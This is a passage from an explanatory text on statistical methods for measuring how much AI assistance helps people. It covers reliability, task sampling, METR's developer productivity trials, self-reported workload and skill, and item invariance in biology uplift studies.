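P is the variance from stable differences between people. PT is the variance that arises because people are better at some tasks than others, PG arises because graders are harder on some people than others, and E is everything else. Suppose P is 4, PT is 6, PG is 1 and E is 3. With three tasks and one grader, reliability is 4/8, or 0.50. Hiring a second grader raises it to 0.57, while doubling the number of tasks raises it to 0.62. Both changes double the marking, so the foundation should spend the money on tasks, provided that its volunteers have the time. (If everyone does everything on one day, the headaches are still hidden in P.)

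### What more items buy

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If one item has reliability r, then k similar items together have

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

An r of 0.2 is common for a single item. Five such items have a reliability of 0.56 (1/1.8), and twenty have a reliability of 0.83 (4/4.8).

*Empathic Prompting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that takes account of users' non-verbal signals, reports an alpha of 0.477 for a rating scale with three questions. This implies a reliability of about 0.23 for each question, so the scale would need about 14 such questions to reach 0.8. With only three, a low alpha was likely from the start. The paper also cites the mixed content of the questions and the small number of participants, who were too few for a precise estimate of alpha.

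Unreliable scores make an effect look smaller, which statisticians call attenuation. Random noise doesn't change how many extra errors the average volunteer finds with a chatbot. It does widen the spread of scores, so the effect shrinks when researchers express it in standard deviations:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

The number of people needed rises in proportion to 1/reliability. For a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations, with 80% power at the usual significance threshold, the figures are roughly these:

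| Items per person | Reliability | Effect as it appears | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 314 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 113 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 88 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 75 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 69 |
| No noise at all | 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 |

A five-item test needs 1.8 times as many people as a perfectly reliable one. Lengthening the test from five items to twenty reduces the number of people needed per group by 38, but going from twenty to forty reduces it by only six more.

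Whether to use more items or more people depends on which are harder to get. The five-item study collects 565 answers per group (5 × 113), and the twenty-item study collects 1,500 (20 × 75). If volunteers are easy to find online and each item takes ten minutes, it is better to recruit many people and give each a few items. If each person has to spend eight weeks in a laboratory, it makes sense to get as many measurements from them as possible. A trial that only compares averages doesn't need a dependable score for any one person.

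A high coefficient isn't the goal in itself, either. Suppose the volunteers' scores have a reliability of 0.7, as in the first example (a variance of 7 from real differences and 3 from noise). The foundation then recruits a more varied group, including some retired bank clerks, which raises the variance from real differences to 17 and reliability to 0.85. But the total variance has doubled from 10 to 20, so the foundation needs twice as many people to detect the same gain in errors found, and would have done better to reduce the noise.

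### Tasks are a sample too

People understand that 200 volunteers are a sample of a larger population, but they tend to forget that the three tasks in the folder are also a sample of all the checking that charities might need. They also tend to forget that a chatbot may help a lot with some of that checking and not at all with the rest.

Suppose that the effect of AI varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A study that uses five tasks has a standard error of 15/√5, or 6.7 points, from the choice of tasks alone. Participants add their own sampling error. If each person's average over the tasks has a standard deviation of 25 points, the totals are:

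| Tasks | People per group | Error from tasks | Error from people | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces it, whereas adding fifteen tasks cuts it by about a third.

The error from tasks doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those five tasks. It matters when a team writes "AI helps novices with bookkeeping" instead of "AI helped novices with these five exercises". Even then, 6.7 points is optimistic because it assumes that the team drew its tasks at random, while real teams pick tasks that fit into two hours and are easy to score.

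Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of design in one study. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they had 60 questions with two people on each. On the coding tasks and the long virology exercise, they had only four tasks, with 15 people on each. The effects on those four tasks varied widely. The AI group scored 61 percentage points higher on one coding task and 5 points lower on the virology exercise, and on another coding task everybody in both groups scored zero. With 15 people per task, split between two groups, chance explains some of that spread, but probably not most of it. A team that had picked only one of these tasks could have reported a large benefit from AI, no difference or a small loss, depending on the task.

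The question sets had the reverse weakness, with many questions but few people. Ten people without a science background answered all of them, about 40 questions each, alternating between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves cancels out differences in general ability, but not differences in how much people gain from a chatbot. If those gains had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error with ten people would be at least 4.7 points, however many questions they answered.

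### Estimating the effect on a new task

A mixed-effects model deals with both samples at once. For success or failure, a simple version is

log-odds of success = a + person + task + (b + task effect) × AI

where AI is 1 for someone in the AI group and 0 otherwise. The constants a and b are averages that apply to everyone. The terms "person", "task" and "task effect" differ for each person or task, and the model treats them as draws from bell curves whose widths it estimates from the data. So b is the average benefit of AI, and the task effect is how far one task departs from that average.

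Because the model treats task effects as draws from a bell curve, it uses data from other tasks to help estimate the effect of a task with little data, which moves that estimate toward the average. It can also predict results for a task that nobody tested by repeatedly drawing a new task effect from the curve. These predictions are less precise when the curve is wider.

The pooled Active Site estimate from Hong and colleagues comes from a Bayesian model of this kind. The ratio of 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) is a prediction for a new participant on a new task of the same sort. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%. For the three core tasks that participants did, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

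They also compared how well four versions of the model predicted unseen results. Adding a term for each participant's skill improved the predictions greatly, but sharing information between tasks hardly improved them, which isn't surprising with five tasks. The measured effects ranged from −2.8 to +13.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 6. Each effect also had a standard error of about 6, so chance alone could produce that much variation. The trial therefore can't show whether AI helped more with some tasks than with others, and the width of the interval for a new task must depend a good deal on what the modelers assumed before they saw the data.

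Hong and colleagues write that the upper limit likely rules out average effects above 2.6-fold. That is a fair reading if the next task resembles these five, but all five came from a single laboratory procedure and they weren't independent. Participants had to keep cells alive before they could attempt virus production, they chose which tasks to work on, and the last task opened only in the second half of the trial. Someone who never got to a task counts as failing it. Adding participants would have narrowed the interval somewhat, but learning how much the effect varies across tasks would have taken many more of them.

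### Reliability in the two groups

A single reliability coefficient for a whole study can hide a difference between the groups. Suppose the control group has the same variances as before, 7 for real differences and 3 for noise, so its reliability is 0.7. In the AI group, the chatbot does much of the work for everyone, which reduces the variance from real differences to 3, while its randomness raises the noise variance to 4. The AI group's reliability is then only 3/7, or 0.43.

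Alpha could just as well rise with AI. In the Active Site trial, some participants hardly used the AI, while the heaviest user got through 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text). If skill with chatbots affects every item, scores in the AI group will spread out and alpha will rise. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a programming test on which syntax, logic and debugging are separate skills without AI but merge into the single skill of getting the task done with it. Alpha would rise on such a test even though the test would now measure something different.

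In the Active Site data, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.95 times the odds of success at growing cells in the control group and 1.84 times the odds in the AI group. This comparison is indirect and both estimates are imprecise, but AI access didn't visibly reduce the differences between people on this task.

Teams should calculate reliability separately for each group because, as with grader agreement, a large gap between the groups inflates a pooled figure. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* calculates it for each experimental condition. Its questionnaire on how well people understand a system has an alpha between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the condition.

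### What uplift studies report

Researchers who use questionnaires routinely report alpha, but the practice seems much less established for performance tests. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues give a reliability coefficient among their main results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports none either. Three studies can't establish what most teams do, though one of them is the largest public trial of its kind.

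There are some excuses for not reporting alpha. Psychologists designed it for tests with many items, and the Active Site trial had five tasks that people either completed or didn't. Only ten people answered Zhang and colleagues' question sets, too few for a precise figure. Still, a rough coefficient would have been informative. The Active Site planners assumed that success at growing cells would correlate at 0.4 with success at virus production. If all five tasks had correlated that strongly, a simple count of completed tasks would have had a reliability of about 0.77, which most researchers would accept. The trial's main outcome, success or failure on the three core tasks together, discards much of that information.

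### Describing people instead of testing a hypothesis

Romero-Severson and colleagues think pursuing statistical power is a mistake in this field. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Everyone attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria, and those who failed got a second try.

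| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group is ahead in every row, but chance alone would produce a result at least as favorable to AI as the first row about a quarter of the time. With five people per group, the AI group would need a lead of four successes to reach the usual significance threshold on a one-sided test. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the counts harder to interpret. The paper describes the results as consistent with uplift and recommends testing more participants before estimating its size.

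Under the heading "Description over power", the paper argues that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies in general. Its reasons are that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, that success is too hard to measure, and that decision-makers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. It recommends that researchers instead record in detail what people do: which mistakes they make at each stage, how they question the AI, and what happens when the AI is wrong.

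The best evidence for this view is an observation the team made while preparing the study. In an earlier setup with voice and video, volunteers kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. One clear observation is enough to prove that this happens, and no success rate would have revealed it. It also suggested a possible safeguard, in which models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

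Five people per group aren't enough to show how often a mistake happens or whether it changes who succeeds. Kelly and colleagues don't discuss the Los Alamos paper, but their guidelines amount to a reply. They call for a power analysis before the study starts, as well as screen recordings, chat logs and interviews to explain the numbers. On this view, differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, since with five per group one unusually handy volunteer moves the success rate by 20 percentage points. Descriptions are noisy too, because two observers can disagree about what counts as a mistake, and five people may all happen to avoid the mistake that matters most.

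By December 2025, Anthropic had already used trials with novices in deciding to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. That was a yes-or-no decision, so the claim that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer was also out of date by then. A team could meet part of the objection by reporting only estimates with intervals instead of significance tests, but it would still need enough people and tasks to make the intervals useful.

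The disagreement is narrower than the heading suggests, because Romero-Severson and colleagues say plainly that their argument does not make small studies sufficient. As a rule of thumb, they set the minimum size at one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up on the AI after a failure. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the AI group needs at least 100 people, which is more than Active Site had.

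Some of their advice would also help a conventional trial, such as splitting a procedure into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the previous one. In the Active Site trial, a person who couldn't keep cells alive contributed no information about virus production. With separate segments, the team can measure everyone on every part and so get more data from the same people.

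If ten laboratories each ran ten people through the same segments with the same scoring, a mixed-effects model with an extra term for the laboratory could combine the ten small studies into one large one. Teams would only have to publish their results in enough detail, as the Los Alamos team did with a table of what each of its ten volunteers achieved on each day.

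## Time, effort and self-ratings as measures

Many studies of people working with AI record how long the work takes, how hard it feels, or how much people think the AI helped, and don't score the answers.

Completion time is misleading when some people never finish, even though it looks like the most objective of these measures. Suppose 30 volunteers in the foundation's control group finish checking the accounts, in 80 minutes on average. With a chatbot, 30 similar volunteers average 70 minutes, and 30 weaker ones, who would otherwise have given up, average 110. The finishers in the AI group therefore average 90 minutes, so the chatbot appears to slow people down although it slowed nobody. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the share of each whole group that has finished by a given time, or by using tasks that everyone completes.

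### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial with time as its outcome. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

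Each developer listed real tasks on the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. For every task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A computer then randomly assigned the task to one of these two conditions. In the AI condition, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Developers submitted each finished change to the project's usual review, made any corrections, and reported how long they had spent.

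This design randomizes tasks instead of people, so every developer works in both conditions and differences in skill largely cancel out. It also fixes the list of tasks before assignment. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed changes and found increases of 14% to 51%, but AI can raise those counts by producing wordier code or leading people to split one change into several.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% among the 34 economists and 38% among the 54 machine learning researchers.

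Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found some evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about the tools and so may have overused them, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI's output was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. These explanations are tentative because they rest partly on small subgroups.

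The result doesn't show that AI slowed down most programmers, even in early 2025. The interval is also probably too narrow for a claim about experienced developers in general, because it was calculated as if the 246 tasks were independent, although they came from only 16 people.

### A forecast as a control variable

Some programming tasks take 20 minutes and others take four hours, whoever does them. In a simple comparison of averages, all of that variation is noise. Becker and colleagues removed much of it by including each developer's forecast of the time without AI in a regression:

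log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + noise

change in time = e^β − 1

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so an increase from 20 to 24 minutes counts the same as an increase from five hours to six. A β of 0.174 corresponds to 19% more time.

The forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. If the correlation is similar on the logarithmic scale, they removed about a third of the variance, much as the arithmetic exercise did for the foundation's accounts test. They also corrected for a chance difference in task size. The tasks with AI were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without it, compared with 106 for the other tasks. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. Dividing out the difference in forecasts reduces this to about 22%, and the remaining difference from 19% may come from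 the logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less weight.

Developers have to make the forecast before the assignment, because someone who has learned that a task must be done without AI might raise the estimate. The regression would then attribute part of AI's effect to the difficulty of the task. The forecast doesn't have to be accurate. If every developer guesses half the true time, the constant α absorbs the error. The developers in this trial were wrong about whether AI would save time, but their forecasts were good enough to separate big tasks from small ones.

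The developers were also good at reporting how long a task had taken. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the recorded times gave a slowdown of 25%, and the developers' own reports gave 24%. They couldn't report how long the same task would have taken in the other condition, because nobody observes that. After months of practice, their estimate of how much AI sped them up fell only from 24% to 20%.

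### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer considered the experiment's data a reliable signal. Ten of the original developers had returned, and 47 new ones had joined from a wider range of projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

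METR (2026) reports the late-2025 results as a "speedup" of −18% and −4%, which sounds like a slowdown. The numbers are changes in the time a task takes, so a negative number means that AI saved time:

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

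Both later intervals include zero. The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger than the evidence for either saving. If these are 95% intervals and the two estimates are independent, the gap between the first trial's +19% and the later −18% is about 2.3 standard errors. But only ten of the 16 developers came back, and the other six may have differed from them.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. If the developer holds back those two, the experiment measures a saving of 10% when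 the true average is 24%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably made the selection worse, because developers gave up less money by refusing, and it makes the two experiments harder to compare.

Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up mostly on long tasks, the tasks they do finish make work without AI look quicker than it is, which again hides a benefit of AI.

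Time became hard to define once developers used agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with many steps on their own. If a developer gives an agent a task, spends 50 minutes on unrelated work and then checks the result for ten minutes, the task took an hour by the clock but only ten minutes of attention. Reporting an hour hides most of the saving. Reporting ten minutes could exaggerate it if the developer kept glancing at the agent and did the other work more slowly, so the direction of the bias depends on how people count. Differences in quality, which some developers also mentioned, can bias the measure in either direction too. Time understates the benefit if the version made with AI has better tests and documentation, and overstates it if the code is worse.

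METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It also thinks AI likely sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much more. Treating the estimates as a lower bound assumes that developers know roughly which tasks AI helps with most. The 2025 trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about the average speedup, but people who are too optimistic overall can still rank their tasks correctly.

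An outside reanalysis gives this some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample, with savings of 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimenting to find a large difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. For the developer who seemed to benefit most, the estimated saving was 25%.

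TFD then tried a rough adjustment, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those AI had helped most. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. TFD intended this to be a high estimate and warns that no calculation can correct for data nobody collected. The true saving could still be higher, since the developers who refused might gain more than anyone who stayed.

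METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to submit all their tasks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would remove the choice altogether, at some cost in realism. METR could also assign whole developers to work with or without AI, but then even more people might refuse, and the comparison would have less power. (Other studies face the same reluctance to give up AI.)

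### Time saved and value gained

Perfect timing would still leave open which tasks to time, because people change what they do once AI makes some work cheap. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change, and the programmer now produces four documents and eight changes a day. The benefit depends on the question:

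- speedup on the old tasks = 8 hours / 6 hours = 1.33
- speedup on the new tasks = 12 hours / 8 hours = 1.50
- gain in value = √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) = 1.41, if a day's value is √(documents × changes)

Under simplifying assumptions, including that people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two speedups. The three figures can differ widely. If a code change took five hours before AI and takes one hour with it, the speedups become 1.67 and 3.00, and the gain in value becomes 2.24. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. The speedup on such a task may be enormous even though the task has little value.

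Survey answers show the same pattern. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027.

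Respondents' answers to different questions were moderately consistent, and METR discarded only 3% of the responses as anomalous. However, it looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong views on AI. METR advises companies that run such surveys to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff.

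An alternative is to estimate time savings from records of the work. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of successful work. It measured the time spent with AI by counting each ten-minute window in which the person typed a message, only once even if several agents were running. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average.

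METR treats these speedup figures, calculated from transcripts and a language model's time estimates, as a soft upper bound. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to the AI, including some they wouldn't have done otherwise. In a check on 34 pieces of work, the language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own and tended to be too long. When staff estimated their speedup for the same days' work, every answer was lower than the calculated figure, so self-reports aren't always the most inflated measure available.

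Counting code can overstate gains in output because developers may write more code for the same task when they use AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would be √8, or about 2.8, times as high under a simple economic model. But in the 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the factor at Anthropic were 1.83, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, contributors would be merging 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for the extra code per task, and total output would be about 2.1 times as high.

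Self-reports at Anthropic were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR, which had access to internal data, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people had answered with little effort and that individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide acceleration. Exaggeration therefore doesn't explain the whole gap between 12 and 2, since research also depends on computing power, which doesn't grow when researchers work faster. Outsiders can't examine the gap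 much further because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of its most informative evidence redacted at Anthropic's request.

### Rated workload

Some developers in METR's 2025 trial said that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards. They may have misjudged their speed or been willing to work more slowly if the work felt easier. Completion times can't show which explanation is right, but a workload questionnaire might help.

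The standard self-rating questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After finishing a task, a person rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100 in steps of five: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Higher numbers mean more workload, so on the performance scale 0 means perfect and 100 means failure, which is easy to get backwards. In the original version, participants also weighted the six scales. Because weighting takes time and has no clear benefit, most researchers now add or average the unweighted ratings.

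The six ratings tend to rise and fall together, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence. They are still worth examining separately, because a chatbot that lowers mental demand by 20 points and raises frustration by 20 leaves the total unchanged, even though the work has become quite different. A score of 55 means little by itself, because no total marks the point at which a task becomes too much for people. Researchers usually have the same person do comparable tasks under different conditions, because two people may rate the same workload differently, one at 55 and the other at 35.

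Comparing two separate groups is harder. Randomization spreads the severe and generous raters across both groups, but control participants may still be annoyed that they didn't get the chatbot, which may raise their frustration ratings. Volunteers with a chatbot might give low ratings because it handles the tedious matching well, or because they have stopped checking its answers. The foundation would need the scores on the planted errors to tell which.

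Other ways of measuring workload have drawbacks too. A second task, such as responding to a sound, shows how much attention a person has to spare but adds to the workload. Measuring pupil size and brain signals requires special equipment, and researchers don't agree on which signals are most reliable. Kuo and colleagues tested whether AI agents could predict people's workload ratings before anyone attempted a task. The predictions came closest when the agents acted out the task in the role of a particular person, but agents and people still responded to different sources of workload. Such predictions might help a team improve a task before its pilot, but they can't replace participants' ratings.

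### Confidence

Researchers can compare people's confidence with their results. The foundation could ask its volunteers how likely each entry they flag is to be a real error. Suppose volunteers with a chatbot are 85% confident on average and correct on 70% of the entries they flag, while those without it are 65% confident and correct on 60%. The chatbot has increased their accuracy, but it has also increased their overconfidence from 5 percentage points to 15. An overconfident volunteer is less likely to ask an accountant for a second look, so the foundation should care about both changes.

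To encourage honest answers, a study can attach a penalty to each stated probability p, namely (1 − p)² if the entry is a real error and p² if it isn't. For a volunteer who believes that the chance of a real error is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q, so it pays to state one's real belief. Small changes can spoil this property. METR paid the experts who forecast its 2025 result under a similar rule, but it didn't let any payment fall below zero. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that, with this floor, an honest forecast doesn't always earn the most.

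### Self-rated and tested skill with AI

Studies often ask participants to rate their own skill with AI, since a chatbot may help experienced users more. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, cite research finding that these ratings correlate weakly or not at all with tested knowledge. With a correlation of 0.2, about 56% of people who rate themselves in the top half would score in the top half, compared with 50% if the ratings were random.

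They developed a multiple-choice test, the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), to measure knowledge directly. They gathered 282 questions from existing tests and online courses, removed duplicates and unclear wording, and added some questions of their own, many of them on generative AI. This left 107 questions, which 514 adults in Germany answered online. The team then used an item response model to choose 51. The model extends the two-parameter model with a value c for guessing:

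P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ability (θ), difficulty (b) and discrimination (a) work as before. The parameter c is the chance that someone with very little ability answers correctly, which would be 0.25 for blind guessing among four options.

The final test has an alpha of 0.83. Its precision varies with ability, with a reliability of 0.93 for people somewhat below average and 0.77 for the very strongest. To check validity, Markus and colleagues set four criteria:

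- a correlation of at least 0.30 with twelve questions from two earlier tests of AI knowledge
- a correlation of at most 0.20 with a questionnaire on which people rate their own AI skills
- higher scores for people with a computer science background
- a correlation of at least 0.40 with a five-question quiz on practical problems that need technical knowledge

Requiring a *low* correlation with self-ratings makes sense if the aim is to show that the test measures something different. The other criteria are fairly easy to meet. The twelve comparison questions came from the same pool as the AICOS questions, and a correlation of 0.30 means that two tests of supposedly the same thing share only 9% of their variance. Markus and colleagues call the quiz a test of predictive validity, but participants took it in the same session as the test. The team also used the same 514 people to choose the 51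 questions and to evaluate the final test, which tends to make a test look better than it is. Estimates for single questions also seem unstable. One question's guessing value was 0.75 when the model included all 107 questions and 0.00 when it included only the final 51.

For an uplift study, the larger difficulty is that AICOS tests what people know about AI rather than how well they use it. Someone who understands how a model learns from data may still ask it vague questions, and an experienced chatbot user may not know how it works. Researchers could measure skill more directly by giving all participants the same short chatbot task on an unrelated subject and scoring the result. If they do this before assignment, they can use the score as a control variable, as METR did with the forecasts, or to check whether skilled users benefit more.

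### When to ask people anyway

Self-reports are the right measure of things that only the participant can observe, such as effort, frustration and confidence. They also work for simple facts about recent events. The developers' reports of how long tasks took matched the screen recordings well, and asking took much less work than watching the videos. Self-reports are less trustworthy when they require people to compare their experience with one they never had.

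For some of those questions, researchers can ask people for a choice instead of an estimate. METR asked its survey respondents what they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and because employers receive much of the value of faster work. It suggests that future studies make the choice real by taking away some people's access for a month.

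People can also explain what is missing from the data. METR asked developers and learned that they were holding back tasks. Without their answers, it might have accepted the small late-2025 speedups as accurate.

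## What a test measures once the participant has AI

A volunteer without a chatbot who reports that the March rent appears twice in a charity's ledger has probably read the ledger carefully and knows that charities sometimes pay a bill twice. A volunteer with a chatbot may have photographed the pages, received a list of nine doubtful entries and worked out which were real errors. Another may have copied out the whole list without reading it. All three earn the point, but the item tests attention and bookkeeping knowledge in the first volunteer, the ability to check a chatbot's answer in the second, and little more than access to a chatbot in the third.

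People are more likely to copy a chatbot's answer when an item is harder, so scores on items that are too difficult for them mostly reflect the chatbot's ability. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), participants answered exam questions with a chatbot's help. College math was too difficult for most participants in the pilots, and they tended to accept the chatbot's first answer, so the team used fewer of those questions.

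### One item in two groups

Measurement invariance is the property that an item measures the same thing, on the same scale, in two groups. It requires that, at every level of ability θ,

P(right | θ, AI group) = P(right | θ, control group)

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people in two groups have different chances of getting it right. A math question about cricket scores is a typical example, because people who have never seen cricket do worse on it than others who are just as good at math. Test designers usually remove such items as unfair.

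To look for DIF, researchers sort people by their score on all the other items and compare the groups within each band. Suppose one of the foundation's twelve errors involves a handwritten receipt in Polish for less than the amount on the expense claim. A chatbot can read a photograph of it in seconds, while control participants have to decipher the handwriting and type it into a translation site. The results might be:

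| Other errors found (of 11) | Control group, right on receipt | AI group, right on receipt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 2 of 40 (5%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| 5 to 8 | 7 of 35 (20%) | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| 9 to 11 | 12 of 25 (48%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

In every row, the AI group's odds of success are more than four times the control group's. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which pools the rows while comparing only people in the same row, gives an odds ratio of 4.3, so the receipt clearly shows DIF.

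Whether the foundation should follow the usual practice and drop the receipt depends on whether real charities receive receipts in foreign languages. The odds ratio is 4.3 in either case, so it can't be used to decide. If charities do receive them, help with reading them is part of what a chatbot offers, and dropping the item would remove some of the benefit that the study was meant to measure. If they never do, the item inflates the uplift and should be dropped.

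### Why an invariance test can't settle the question

A deeper problem with the table is that the AI group also had the chatbot for the other eleven errors, so two people in the same row don't have equal ability in the ordinary sense. A volunteer who found seven errors with the chatbot might have found only four without it.

The Rasch model makes the difficulty precise. Suppose that access to the chatbot raises the log-odds of success by 0.8 on the double rent payment and by 2.3 on the receipt. Since the model depends only on the gap between a person's ability and an item's difficulty, at least three descriptions fit these gains equally well:

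| Change in ability | Change in the rent item | Change in the receipt item |
|---|---|---|
| Up 0.8 | None | 1.5 easier |
| Up 2.3 | 1.5 harder | None |
| None | 0.8 easier | 2.3 easier |

All three predict exactly the same answers, so more volunteers wouldn't help to choose between them. To choose, standard methods assume that some items, often the majority, work identically in both groups, and measure the rest against those. That assumption is reasonable for comparing two countries on a math test with one question about cricket. In an uplift study, the AI may change how people answer every item, and then no item can serve as the reference.

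Passing the invariance test isn't reassuring either, because if the chatbot adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a correct answer on every item, the test will find perfect invariance whether the volunteers understood the accounts better or just copied more. A stricter invariance test also compares how well each item discriminates in the two groups. Lower discrimination in the AI group would show that volunteers' own skill matters less to their scores, but a very good tool would be expected to have the same effect.

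A test that everyone takes without AI before assignment solves part of this. It measures each person's ability without AI, so the foundation can estimate how much access to the chatbot changes the odds of a correct answer on each item for people who started out equal. To find out whether that change comes from better bookkeeping or from copying, the foundation needs other evidence, such as chat logs, the chatbot's own score on the items, and a later test without it.

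### Novices and models on the same questions

Zhang and colleagues collected the models' own scores in their February 2026 study of 57 novices. Ten had no science background and worked through six sets of written questions over two months. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program in Python, typically did one coding or design task each, for up to 13 hours. The AI group could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4.

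The AI group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks, and overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The study's figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

Novices with AI also beat the experts' scores on three of the four benchmarks that had them. This sounds like a transformation of the novices, but the models could often do better without any novice:

| Question set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
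|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) |
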